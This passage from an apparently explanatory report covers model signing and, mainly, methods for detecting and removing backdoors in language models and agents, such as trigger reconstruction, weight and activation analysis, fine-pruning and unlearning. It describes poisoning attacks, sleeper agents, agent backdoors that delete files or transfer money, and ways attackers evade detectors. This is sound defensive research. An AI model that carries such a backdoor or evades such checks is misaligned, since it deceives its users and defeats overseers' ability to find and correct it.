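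The result reflects poor record-keeping, and many of the files are probably reproducible. The original weights and other necessary data seemed to be available for up to 148 of the 198 files. In a trial with four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly on a common type of processor. They had to supply a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, neither of which was on the model pages. Publishing both would take very little effort.

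Accepting small differences instead of requiring an exact match would be risky. Liu and Tsai tried to distinguish ordinary rounding differences from tampering statistically, but their test missed a targeted edit. Even an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the compression. If the original developer had prepared weights that misbehave when compressed, as in the attack by Egashira and colleagues, the adopter would reproduce the attack.

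### Adoption by late 2026

NVIDIA has adopted model signing most extensively. It has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also reports that Google's Kaggle hub has integrated the standard, and describes that work as an experiment in making signing easier for publishers.

Signing appears to be much less common on Hugging Face, although there seems to be no public count of its signed models. Verma and Patel say that models in general are rarely signed, and Liu and Tsai found no general system that links compressed copies to signed originals. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face, which could make signing more common, since NVIDIA already signs its own releases.

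### Is a signed model a safe model?

CoSAI argues that signing completely removes the risk of a hub altering a model on its way to the adopter. This is right if the adopter checks the signature and knows the developer's true identity. But signing doesn't prevent many of the attacks in earlier sections, because they happen before anyone signs the model or come from the signer.

| Attack | Hash that the adopter recorded earlier | Signature from the expected developer |
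|---|---|---|
| A hub alters the developer's files | Reveals the change | Reveals the change |
| A look-alike account publishes malware | No help if the adopter recorded the fake's hash | Exposes the fake, if the adopter knows the real developer's identity |
| A thief replaces files in the developer's account | Reveals the change | Reveals the change, unless the thief can also sign as the developer |
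| An attacker publishes a backdoored model under their own name | No help | No help if the adopter trusts the attacker |
| Poisoned web text enters the developer's training data | No help | No help |

A signed model can still be unsafe if its training data was poisoned. Suppose an honest developer trains on a web crawl containing the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues. Every hash will match, the signature will be valid, and the training record will correctly name the crawl, but the model will still produce gibberish when its input contains the trigger. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness, because these depend on the training process and data, and recommends testing the model as well.

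## Detecting a backdoor in a model someone else trained

A valid signature identifies who released a model but does not show whether it has a backdoor, so an adopter must examine the model itself. There are three separate questions: whether the model has a backdoor, what its trigger is, and whether the backdoor is firing on the current input. Finding the trigger also answers the first question, because anyone can then test it on the model. However, a detector may report a suspicious score without revealing the trigger. A monitor that checks whether the backdoor is firing can stop a harmful answer even if the trigger is unknown, but it cannot detect the backdoor until somebody uses the trigger.

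### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

An ordinary test exposes a backdoor only if a test input happens to contain the trigger. If a share q of all inputs contain it, the chance that n random tests include at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If a trigger occurs in one input in a million, 10,000 tests have a 1% chance of including it, and a tester would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance. If the attacker invents a phrase that never occurs in ordinary text, running more tests drawn from ordinary text doesn't help. The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy when the model outputs gibberish but hard when it writes a program with a subtle flaw.

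*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists triggers other than phrases: combinations of ordinary technical terms, the content of a web page that an agent opens, a particular set of tools or permissions, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Passing a chat test therefore doesn't show that a model is safe to use inside an agent, because the trigger may depend on tools that are absent from the chat.

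### Trigger reconstruction with Neural Cleanse

Instead of hoping to meet the trigger, a tester can search for it. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), did this for image classifiers. Their method takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest change that sends every image to that class. The change consists of a pattern and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

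altered image = (1 − m) × original image + m × pattern

The computer adjusts the mask and the pattern to minimise

loss for the chosen class on the altered images + λ × size of the mask

where λ sets how strongly the search favours a small mask. In a clean traffic-sign classifier, turning every sign into a speed limit sign should require changing much of each image. If the classifier has a backdoor for that class, a change the size of a sticker is enough.

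Every class has some smallest change, so finding one proves nothing. The method looks for a class whose change is much smaller than the others:

anomaly index = (median size − size for this class) ÷ typical spread of the sizes

In a sample result for a backdoored traffic-sign classifier, the median size of the change needed for each class was 64.5 and the spread was 13.2, but one class needed a change of only 16.1. That class's anomaly index was (64.5 − 16.1) ÷ 13.2 ≈ 3.7, well above the usual cut-off of 2.

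The comparison works only if most classes are clean and the trigger is a small, fixed pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that such methods miss triggers like a change in the whole image's style. These methods also usually fail on dormant backdoors that fine-tuning has not yet activated.

### Why text is harder to search

A tester can try all 43 possible targets of a traffic-sign classifier, but a language model can produce any text, and the tester doesn't know which text the attacker wants. The inputs are also harder to search. In an image, the tester can use the gradient to adjust a pixel's brightness in small steps, but there are no valid inputs partway between one word and another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^5, or about 3 × 10^23, possible five-token triggers.

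Gradient methods can still suggest which tokens to swap, but they have performed poorly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a public competition in which these methods recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as sampling sentences at random did.

### Trigger in the Haystack

Researchers at Microsoft found a way to narrow the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored language models often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner first gets the model to recite some of this data, then looks for the trigger in what comes out. It has four steps:

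1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it write the rest. Repeat this with 510 settings that control how the model chooses its words.
2. Find fragments of text that recur in the output, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and score how the model reacts.
4. Test whether any of the ten most suspicious fragments greatly changes the model's answers.

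The third step relies on attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt paid them little attention. The trigger also made the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer. The scanner combines these signs into a score, where a lower score is more suspicious:

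score = a × attention from the prompt to the fragment + b × uncertainty of the output + c × log-probability of the normal answer

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of these, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner missed two of the hostile-sentence models because the trigger was not among the selected fragments, and three because it ranked pieces of the hostile sentence above the trigger.

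These results are impressive for a method that needs no clean base model or further training, but they cover a narrow range of backdoors. All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and target behaviour. The weights a and b and the final test differed between the hostile-sentence and insecure-code models, so someone scanning an unknown model would have to run both versions. The reported result for the 13 clean models covers only the hostile-sentence version.

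The backdoors were also unusually easy to memorise, since half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the hostile sentence contained the trigger. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among millions of clean ones might not reproduce them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model. Microsoft adds in a companion post, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

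### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

Zero false alarms in 13 tests does not mean that the false-alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms among 13 independent clean models is (1 − f)^13. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

(1 − f)^13 = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

The result is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as about 21%, although the true rate may be far lower.

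The difference matters greatly if backdoors are rare. Nobody knows how common they are, but suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has one and that the scanner detects 88% of them, as in the main test. Among 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 88 of the 100 backdoored ones. At the upper bound, it would also flag about 20,600 of the 99,900 clean ones, so the share of alarms that are correct would be

88 ÷ (88 + 20,600) ≈ 0.4%

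With a false-alarm rate of 1%, there would be 999 false alarms and the share would be

88 ÷ (88 + 999) ≈ 8%

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.09%. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,400 clean models with no false alarms.

The calculation treats an alarm as a yes or no, but this scanner also returns a candidate trigger that someone can try. One clean model, a version of Llama 2, came close to the alarm threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers very similar. A person who read those answers could probably see that nothing was wrong. An easy second check like this could remove most false alarms, but a detector that returns only a score gives the adopter no obvious next step.

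An all-clear is also informative, but only about backdoors like the ones in the test. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an all-clear would lower the chance of such a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TokenScanner*, built a detector for backdoored LoRA adapters for image generators and measured its false alarms on a much larger sample. They tested it on 840 backdoored adapters and 840 popular public ones that they treated as clean. It flagged 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and 10.95% of the clean ones. If 1 adapter in 1,000 were backdoored, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 5.24% but also lowered detection to 84.29%, and at the same 1-in-1,000 rate only about 1.6% of alarms would be correct. The detector also suggests trigger words to check. For 99.4% of the backdoored adapters, at least one of its top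 five suggestions was part of the real trigger.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

TokenScanner measures how strongly an adapter changes the model's internal response to each word in the vocabulary, since training on a trigger tends to change the response to that word most. It does this without generating any images. An adapter is convenient to examine this way because its file contains only the changes to the base model. For a fully fine-tuned model, the examiner has to subtract the base model's weights first.

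Khilar used this idea to look for triggers in fully fine-tuned language models without running them. Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, and let x be the list of numbers that represents a token when it reaches that matrix. The raw score is the length of the list ΔW × x. This is almost useless by itself because some tokens react strongly to any fine-tuning. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model:

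adjusted score = (raw score − average for clean versions) ÷ spread for clean versions

Suppose a common word has a raw score of 10, but its scores in clean versions average 9.5 with a spread of 1. Its adjusted score is only 0.5. A word with a raw score of 3, an average of 1 and a spread of 0.2 has an adjusted score of 10, so it is far more suspicious.

Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to new triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger. In one case, the method picked out one word of a two-word trigger from among 49,152 tokens. The examiner needs the clean base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, but the fine-tuned versions can come from a different task.

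The method failed against attackers who adapted to it. When the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers the method examines and disguised those layers, the method recovered the trigger in 0 of 16 models. Another attacker trained the backdoor while keeping the trigger's score low, and recovery fell from 2 of 2 models to 0 of 2 at each of four strengths. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on clean inputs didn't change. In all eight of those models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. Reporting a candidate from each place would have caught the trigger, though Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would cause.

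The counted models had fewer than 0.5 billion weights, and one training example in eight contained the trigger. It is unclear whether the method would work on much larger models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones at 1.5 billion weights but did only moderately better than chance at 7 billion.

### A language model as the examiner

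Reading weights can also reveal what a backdoor does, even if its trigger stays unknown. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) studied small models fine-tuned to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, the trigger made the model write code that contacted a different host. A script compared each model with the clean base and with clean fine-tuned versions, then wrote a one-page summary of the words that fine-tuning had affected most. For example, a row in the summary might show that the model now favoured a different ending for a host name over the usual one.

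GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, read this page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the hidden change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, a false-positive rate of 2.2% with a 95% upper bound of 4.1%. At the measured 2.2% rate, if 1 model in 1,000 were backdoored, about 4% of flagged models would have a backdoor.

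GPT-6 Astra's verdicts depended on the evidence. It flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut removed the rows that showed the backdoor, but it flagged 41 when he removed the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the description said the change of host was intended. However, a simple set of rules applied to the same page did nearly as well, and the difference was not statistically significant.

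The summary worked mainly for the kind of backdoor it was designed to reveal. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 12 models that changed a single character of the host name, and 2 of 16 models with harmful behaviours proposed by another language model. It also flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, partly because the page's more informative table covered a component those adapters don't change. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

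A simple comparison of output probabilities did better. Bulut ran the base model and the suspect model on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that the suspect made at least twice as likely. Given this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters, although none of the tasks contained the trigger. The poisoned training had apparently raised the probability of the attacker's host even on ordinary requests, but rarely by enough to change the answer. A tester who compares a model's probabilities with those of a clean base may therefore find backdoors that don't show in the answers.

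Bulut's reviewer and Khilar's method both need the exact base model. The AI agent that audited the altered models in *TrojanMaxxing* did not need it, but the edits in those models were concentrated and fairly conspicuous.

### Comparing the suspect with an imitation

An adopter who lacks the exact base model can make a substitute. In activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, the examiner starts with a clean public model and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute for a given input. The training uses about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these are unlikely to contain the trigger, the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The examiner then looks for prompts on which the two models differ:

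difference score = sum over layers of the distance between the suspect's and the imitation's activations

The difference is often large for prompts that only resemble the trigger, so the examiner may get a useful clue without finding the trigger. One test model had a backdoor that fired when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the group that was simply about Harry Potter ranked first.

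The researchers tested eight backdoored models with about 7 billion weights each. They measured how well each ranking put relevant prompt groups near the top, with 1 as a perfect score. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings. These figures use a version of the difference score that ignores the size of the activations. The lowest score was for a model whose trigger was an arbitrary text marker, which has no related topics that could help reveal it. The researchers deliberately included some prompt groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain some. An examiner with a narrower collection could get weaker clues.

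The method ranks prompts but doesn't determine whether a backdoor exists. Some group will rank first even for a clean model, so a person has to judge whether the top groups look suspicious.

Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an attacker who trains the Harry Potter backdoor to stay hidden from the method. They conclude that hiding it means sacrificing the behaviour. This is only partly right, because a backdoor that works half the time can still do great harm. In one run, the backdoor still fired on 48% of triggered prompts while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place, so an examiner who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

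| Method | Clean model needed for comparison | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | None, but it needs clean images | A possible trigger and its target class |
| Trigger in the Haystack | None | Candidate triggers |
| Khilar's weight scores | The exact base and about five clean fine-tuned versions | One token of the trigger |
| TokenScanner | The base model and a set of clean adapters | A verdict and candidate trigger words |
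| Bulut's summary of weight changes | The exact base and clean fine-tuned versions | A verdict and a description of the hidden behaviour |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Any suitable clean model | A ranking of suspicious prompts |

### Is the backdoor firing now?

Activations can also show whether a backdoor is affecting a particular answer. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, often with a simple linear formula:

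probe score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The probe's developer chooses w and b so that the score is high for one kind of example and low for another. One simple choice for w is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained such probes on the company's own sleeper agents. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, the probes predicted when the models would misbehave and needed only generic contrast pairs for training. Such a pair might be the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, so training the probe doesn't require the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that these techniques need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an examiner normally doesn't have. This is a serious problem when scanning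 a model before release, but much less of one for a monitor that checks every request once the model is in use, because the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger.

A probe can still miss a backdoor if it tests for the wrong thing. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied language models with a harmless backdoor that makes them switch from English to French or German. Earlier work on the French trigger had found that its signal passes through the middle of the network in a form that ordinary language probes miss. A monitor that checked for French there could therefore miss the trigger, even though the model would answer in French.

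Antoun and colleagues broke the activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily cause the model to switch languages. For the German trigger, the best feature at one layer of the larger model scored 0.946, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But artificially activating any one candidate feature switched at most 7% of ordinary prompts to German. A feature that only accompanies the backdoor is good enough for an alarm, but switching it off may leave the backdoor working. The researchers also chose the features using triggers they already knew, which the user of an unknown model could not do.

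### Why no test can find every backdoor

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient test, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard. Khilar summarises their strongest result, which holds even when the examiner can see all of a model's weights. It applies to two kinds of simple two-layer network whose first-layer weights are random. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution with a secret pattern and can use the pattern to create inputs that change the network's answer.

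The proof for the first kind of network assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard. Roughly, this means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish ordinary random points from points with a hidden wave-like pattern along a secret direction. The proof for the second kind assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard, which here means detecting slightly more variation along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates.

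"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. For every efficient test,

| P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model) | ≤ ε

where ε becomes extremely small as the networks grow. A test that flags 90% of these backdoored models must therefore also flag about 90% of clean ones. The proof works by contradiction, since anyone with a better test could use it to detect the secret pattern and so solve the problem assumed to be hard. The limit also covers trigger reconstruction, because an examiner who found a working trigger would have detected the backdoor.

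This rules out an efficient test that reliably separates backdoored from clean models whatever the attacker does. A test can still detect particular attacks, such as the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues found in 36 of 41 models. Those backdoors came from ordinary training on poisoned examples, which left traces that the attacker had not tried to hide.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker constructs the weights. A malicious publisher can do this, but someone who only plants text on the web cannot. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that such an outsider is more limited, because the model must learn to recognise the trigger from examples. The outsider therefore cannot plant a recognition rule that is too hard to learn. According to Kaneko, an examiner with access to the weights can reconstruct any rule that the model does learn.

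Malicious publishers have more options, and later proofs have added to them. Khilar reports that Choudhary and colleagues obtained a similar result for widely used types of pretrained image networks. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for a class of deep networks, in which even an examiner with all the weights and unlimited computing power could not reliably detect the backdoor.

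## Removing a backdoor and limiting the damage it can do

An adopter who cannot rule out a backdoor can modify the model as if it had one. Some modifications erase the link between the trigger and the attacker's action, so the trigger has no more effect than any other input. Others only suppress the action, and the model still recognises the trigger. An adopter can also leave the model unchanged and limit its access to data and tools, so that a working backdoor does less harm.

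*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives a precise definition of removal. Let x be an ordinary prompt and τ(x) the same prompt with the trigger added. The treated model should meet two conditions:

treated model's answers to τ(x) ≈ backdoored model's answers to x

treated model's answers to x ≈ backdoored model's answers to x

If both conditions hold, the trigger no longer affects the model's answers and the treatment has done no other damage. A model that only suppresses the backdoored action can meet both, because the definition covers only answers. But later training can undo suppression, as happened when researchers trained sleeper agents to talk like pirates and then to speak normally again. Checking the first condition also requires the trigger, which this study assumes the defender knows.

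### Fine-pruning

Clean fine-tuning hardly changes neurons that clean inputs never activate, so a backdoor in those neurons can survive it. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) therefore combines pruning, which deletes neurons, with fine-tuning. The defender runs clean examples through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and deletes the least active neurons until accuracy falls by a set amount. Fine-tuning on clean data then restores the lost accuracy.

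An attacker who expects pruning can evade it by pruning the network first, training the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then restoring the deleted neurons as decoys. In a speech recogniser, pruning cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 77% to 13% and lowered accuracy by 4%. Getting the same protection against the version with decoys lowered accuracy by 55%. Fine-tuning on clean data can help because the backdoor shares neurons with clean inputs, and the training changes those neurons.

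The table gives attack success rates for both kinds of backdoor.

| Classifier | Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | With decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Spoken digits | With decoys | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | With decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

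The traffic-sign attack was harder to stop because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. It requires the model's weights and a set of clean examples. The fine-tuning took a few minutes on powerful processors.

Liu and colleagues do not guarantee that the backdoor will be removed, because an attacker could supply weights that retain it after fine-tuning on clean data. The Poison-then-Hide backdoor, for example, partly returned when a fine-pruned model was fine-tuned again.

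### Damping a few neurons in a language model

Deleting idle neurons works less well in language models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more selective method called DeCNIP. The paper studies backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. DeCNIP searches for a short string that makes the model respond to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's activation with and without the string, and shrinks the weights of the roughly 0.1% of neurons that change most.

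The strings were mostly gibberish unrelated to the attackers' triggers, but they worked almost as well. A defender may therefore need only an input that has the same effect as the real trigger. Across five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, average attack success fell from 65.18% to 2.90% after treatment with the strings DeCNIP had found, and to 2.52% with the original triggers. Ordinary pruning reduced it to 29.86% and safety fine-tuning to 22.61%, although fine-tuning did better than DeCNIP on one model. The treated models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks.

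In the experiments, DeCNIP's search kept only strings that worked at least 90% as well as the attacker's own trigger, a threshold that a real defender couldn't set without knowing that trigger. The method also relies on knowing what kind of harm to look for, so finding a backdoor that inserts subtle flaws into code would require a different search objective. The treatment seems to suppress the backdoor rather than erase it. In the treated models, harmful requests with the trigger still produced a distinct pattern of activations in the middle layers, which came to resemble the pattern for a refused request only near the end of the network.

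### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". If the teacher is clean and the student is the suspect model, the defender minimises

average difference between the student's and the teacher's outputs on clean inputs

In distillation defences, the student and teacher models may already give the same answers to clean inputs, which leaves little to correct. Some methods therefore also train the student to match the teacher's internal activations. The defender needs clean data and a trustworthy teacher, and has to run both models during training. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) rates the computation needed for one well-known distillation defence as high, compared with moderate for fine-pruning, and lists the distillation defence as suitable only for classifiers.

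Lethe merges the suspect model with a clean one that the defender trains on less than 10% of the original training data. The simplest kind of merging averages the two sets of weights, so a trigger weight of v in the suspect model and 0 in the clean one becomes v/2, which may be too small to outweigh the rest of the input. Lethe also adds harmless explanations of key words to each prompt, and the combination cut the success of some attacks by up to 98%. But Chen and colleagues assume that the defender supplied the pretrained model and only outsourced its fine-tuning. Someone who downloads an already backdoored model may have no clean version to start from.

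A defender who has a working trigger can train the suspect model to answer prompts containing the trigger as it answers the same prompts without it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) did this with reconstructed triggers on models that generate text by filling in blanks. Training on 512 unlabelled prompts for 600 steps cut average attack success from 95% to 1% and hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers. The method needs no separate clean model as a teacher, but it depends on finding the trigger.

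### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training, which searches over inputs, usually misses an arbitrary trigger. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activations instead. A trigger works by changing those activations, so a suitable disturbance may reproduce its effect without the trigger itself. If h is the list of activations and δ the disturbance, each round has two steps:

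1. Choose a δ, up to a size limit, that makes a bad answer as likely as possible when the activations are h + δ.
2. Adjust the weights so that the model gives a good answer in spite of δ.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested this method on five models that gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret keyword. The defender did not know the keyword but had general examples of harmful text. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. In one backdoored model, the score with the keyword rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after ordinary training on preferred and rejected answers, and to 2.7 with latent adversarial training added.

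They suggest that the method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, but in their own results some of the backdoors were only weakened. In another model, the score with the keyword rose from −4.6 to 0.0, while the score without it was 3.9. The keyword still made the answers much worse, so this model fails the first condition for removal.

Each training run took less than 12 hours on a single processor, and adding the latent disturbances lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point. But the researchers found the method difficult to tune, and they tested only models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

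### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Training a model to ignore a trigger is fairly easy if the defender knows the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied whether removing a known backdoor also removes an unknown one. The defender plants their own backdoor in the suspect model, then trains the model to unlearn it, and hopes that this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

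The researchers used agents based on Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights. Each trigger was a location, a range of internet addresses, a language or a formal style of writing. The seven possible actions included deleting files, sending a file to an outsider, changing a password and transferring money. The researchers trained the agent to write a fixed phrase, such as "Trigger subnet detected!", before acting, which let them measure recognition of the trigger separately from the action.

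They ran 115 experiments with different pairs of backdoors. The table shows the state of the attacker's backdoor after the defender planted the second one but before unlearning.

| Outcome | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the agent still recognised the trigger but had stopped performing the original action | 19 |
| Partly preserved | 10 |
| Persistent | 15 |
| Second backdoor failed to install | 15 |

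These numbers are counts, but the first four are also percentages of the 100 experiments in which the second backdoor was planted. The reported erasure rate of 56% excludes the 15 experiments in which planting failed. Out of all 115 experiments, the rate is 49%.

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's planted action at least half the time. This happened mostly when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. Those matched triggers also shared a recognition phrase. No original backdoor persisted when the types matched. A defender does not know which type of trigger the attacker used, but could perhaps cover several common types.

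Huang and colleagues describe the defender's planted action as harmless, in which case rerouting would do little harm. But in the experiments, the defender's and the attacker's actions both came from the same list of mostly harmful ones, so it is unclear whether a harmless backdoor would displace the attacker's as well.

The second step trained the agent to respond well to the defender's trigger, and Huang and colleagues report that this removed almost all the surviving backdoors. In the 40 runs they detail, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of the 22 where the agent learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of the 18 where it learned to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the action. Many of the original backdoors in these runs had already stopped working after the first step, so unlearning does not account for all 35 of these results. Agents trained to carry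 on with the task completed ordinary tasks at a rate about four percentage points lower.

Planting several backdoors together made them harder to erase. In models with two to four original backdoors, planting another erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Unlearning the added backdoor then left 19 of 21 original backdoors below 5% success. In a separate test, the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned that backdoor directly, which also removed 52 of the 60 others. Unlearning the address-range trigger helped least. In one case, a money-transfer backdoor with a French trigger still worked every time afterwards.

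The attacker's training data also affected whether a backdoor survived. Huang and colleagues took five of the most persistent backdoors and planted them again using example recordings from a different language model. The new versions initially worked as well as the originals, but the defender's added backdoor erased four of the five. An attacker could therefore try several data sources and keep the most durable backdoor. The study tested only one base model and ordinary backdoors, none of them designed to survive as P-Trojan and PersistBD are, so the defense may work less often against a determined attacker than the reported success rates suggest.

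### Traces inside the treated agent

An agent trained to acknowledge and refuse a trigger still recognises it, and the recognition rate was 100% in all three such models tested. Another agent, trained to carry on with its task, behaved normally when it met the original trigger. Its activations were examined with the J-lens, a method that estimates which words an intermediate activation makes the model more likely to write. At some layers, words related to the trigger were still among the ten most favoured.

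This is a single example, and it is weaker evidence of recognition than it seems. Before treatment, the same words were also prominent when the agent received a harmless address, so their presence may mean only that the agent had learned to think about triggers in general. The researchers also calibrated the lens on the backdoor and decontamination data, which could make such words more likely to appear. They did not test whether further training could turn the remaining traces back into a working backdoor.

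### When no attack appears after treatment

A defender who does not know the trigger learns almost nothing from the absence of attacks, since the backdoor would not have appeared in ordinary tests before treatment either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and the treatment removes 90% of such backdoors. The chance that one remains is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

Now suppose the defender runs 10,000 tests that together have a 1% chance of including the trigger, and nothing happens. The chance of a remaining backdoor falls only to

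(0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0099, or 0.99%

A defender's evidence that a treatment removed a backdoor comes almost entirely from the treatment's success rate on other backdoors, and that evidence is only as good as their resemblance to the real one. If the defender plants a second backdoor and unlearns it, its disappearance doesn't prove that the original is gone. In the 40 detailed runs of Huang and colleagues, the planted action succeeded at most 2% of the time after unlearning, but in five of those runs the original backdoor still succeeded at least 5% of the time.

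A defender can learn more by planting several known backdoors, unlearning one and testing whether the others still work. If they do, the unlearning is too weak. If they disappear, the attacker's backdoor may be gone too, but it could be more durable than the planted ones.

### Removal without detection

The 2022 proof that some backdoors are undetectable does not rule out removing them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

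Their starting point is an old method for correcting a faulty program. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, meaning that it keeps only the last two digits, but it is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find 20 + 30 safely, a user picks a random number, say 57, and asks for three other results:

20 + 57 = 77

30 − 57 = 73 (modulo 100)

77 + 73 = 50 (modulo 100)

The random number cancels out. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result gives the correct sum almost every time. An error planted at 20 + 30 has no effect because the user never asks that question.

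The same idea works for a model that predicts a number if the true relationship is close to linear. To get a safe answer for an input x*, which the attacker may have chosen, the defender picks two points on a line through x*, sampled so that each point, taken alone, is a uniformly random input. The attacker cannot have corrupted many such points without spoiling the model's average accuracy. If the points are 1 and 2 units from x* and the model predicts 13 and 16, extending the line back gives 10 at x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median. Using points close to x* would be less safe, because an attacker could corrupt that whole neighbourhood and barely change average accuracy.

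The guarantee has two conditions. First, the model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a small random sample. Second, the true answers must come from a suitable family of functions. These families include functions that are nearly linear or polynomial, and yes-or-no functions built from a limited number of strong patterns, such as shallow decision trees. The proofs also assume uniformly distributed inputs. The defender usually has to assume that the second condition holds, but this is an assumption about the task, not about the attacker.

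The defender may need a very accurate model. For n input features, the basic linear method requires the model's usual error to be 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept. With 100 features and an acceptable error of 1, the model must usually be accurate to within 0.0005. However, the number of queries does not grow with n, and the defender needs no labelled data, whereas learning the function from scratch would take at least on the order of n examples.

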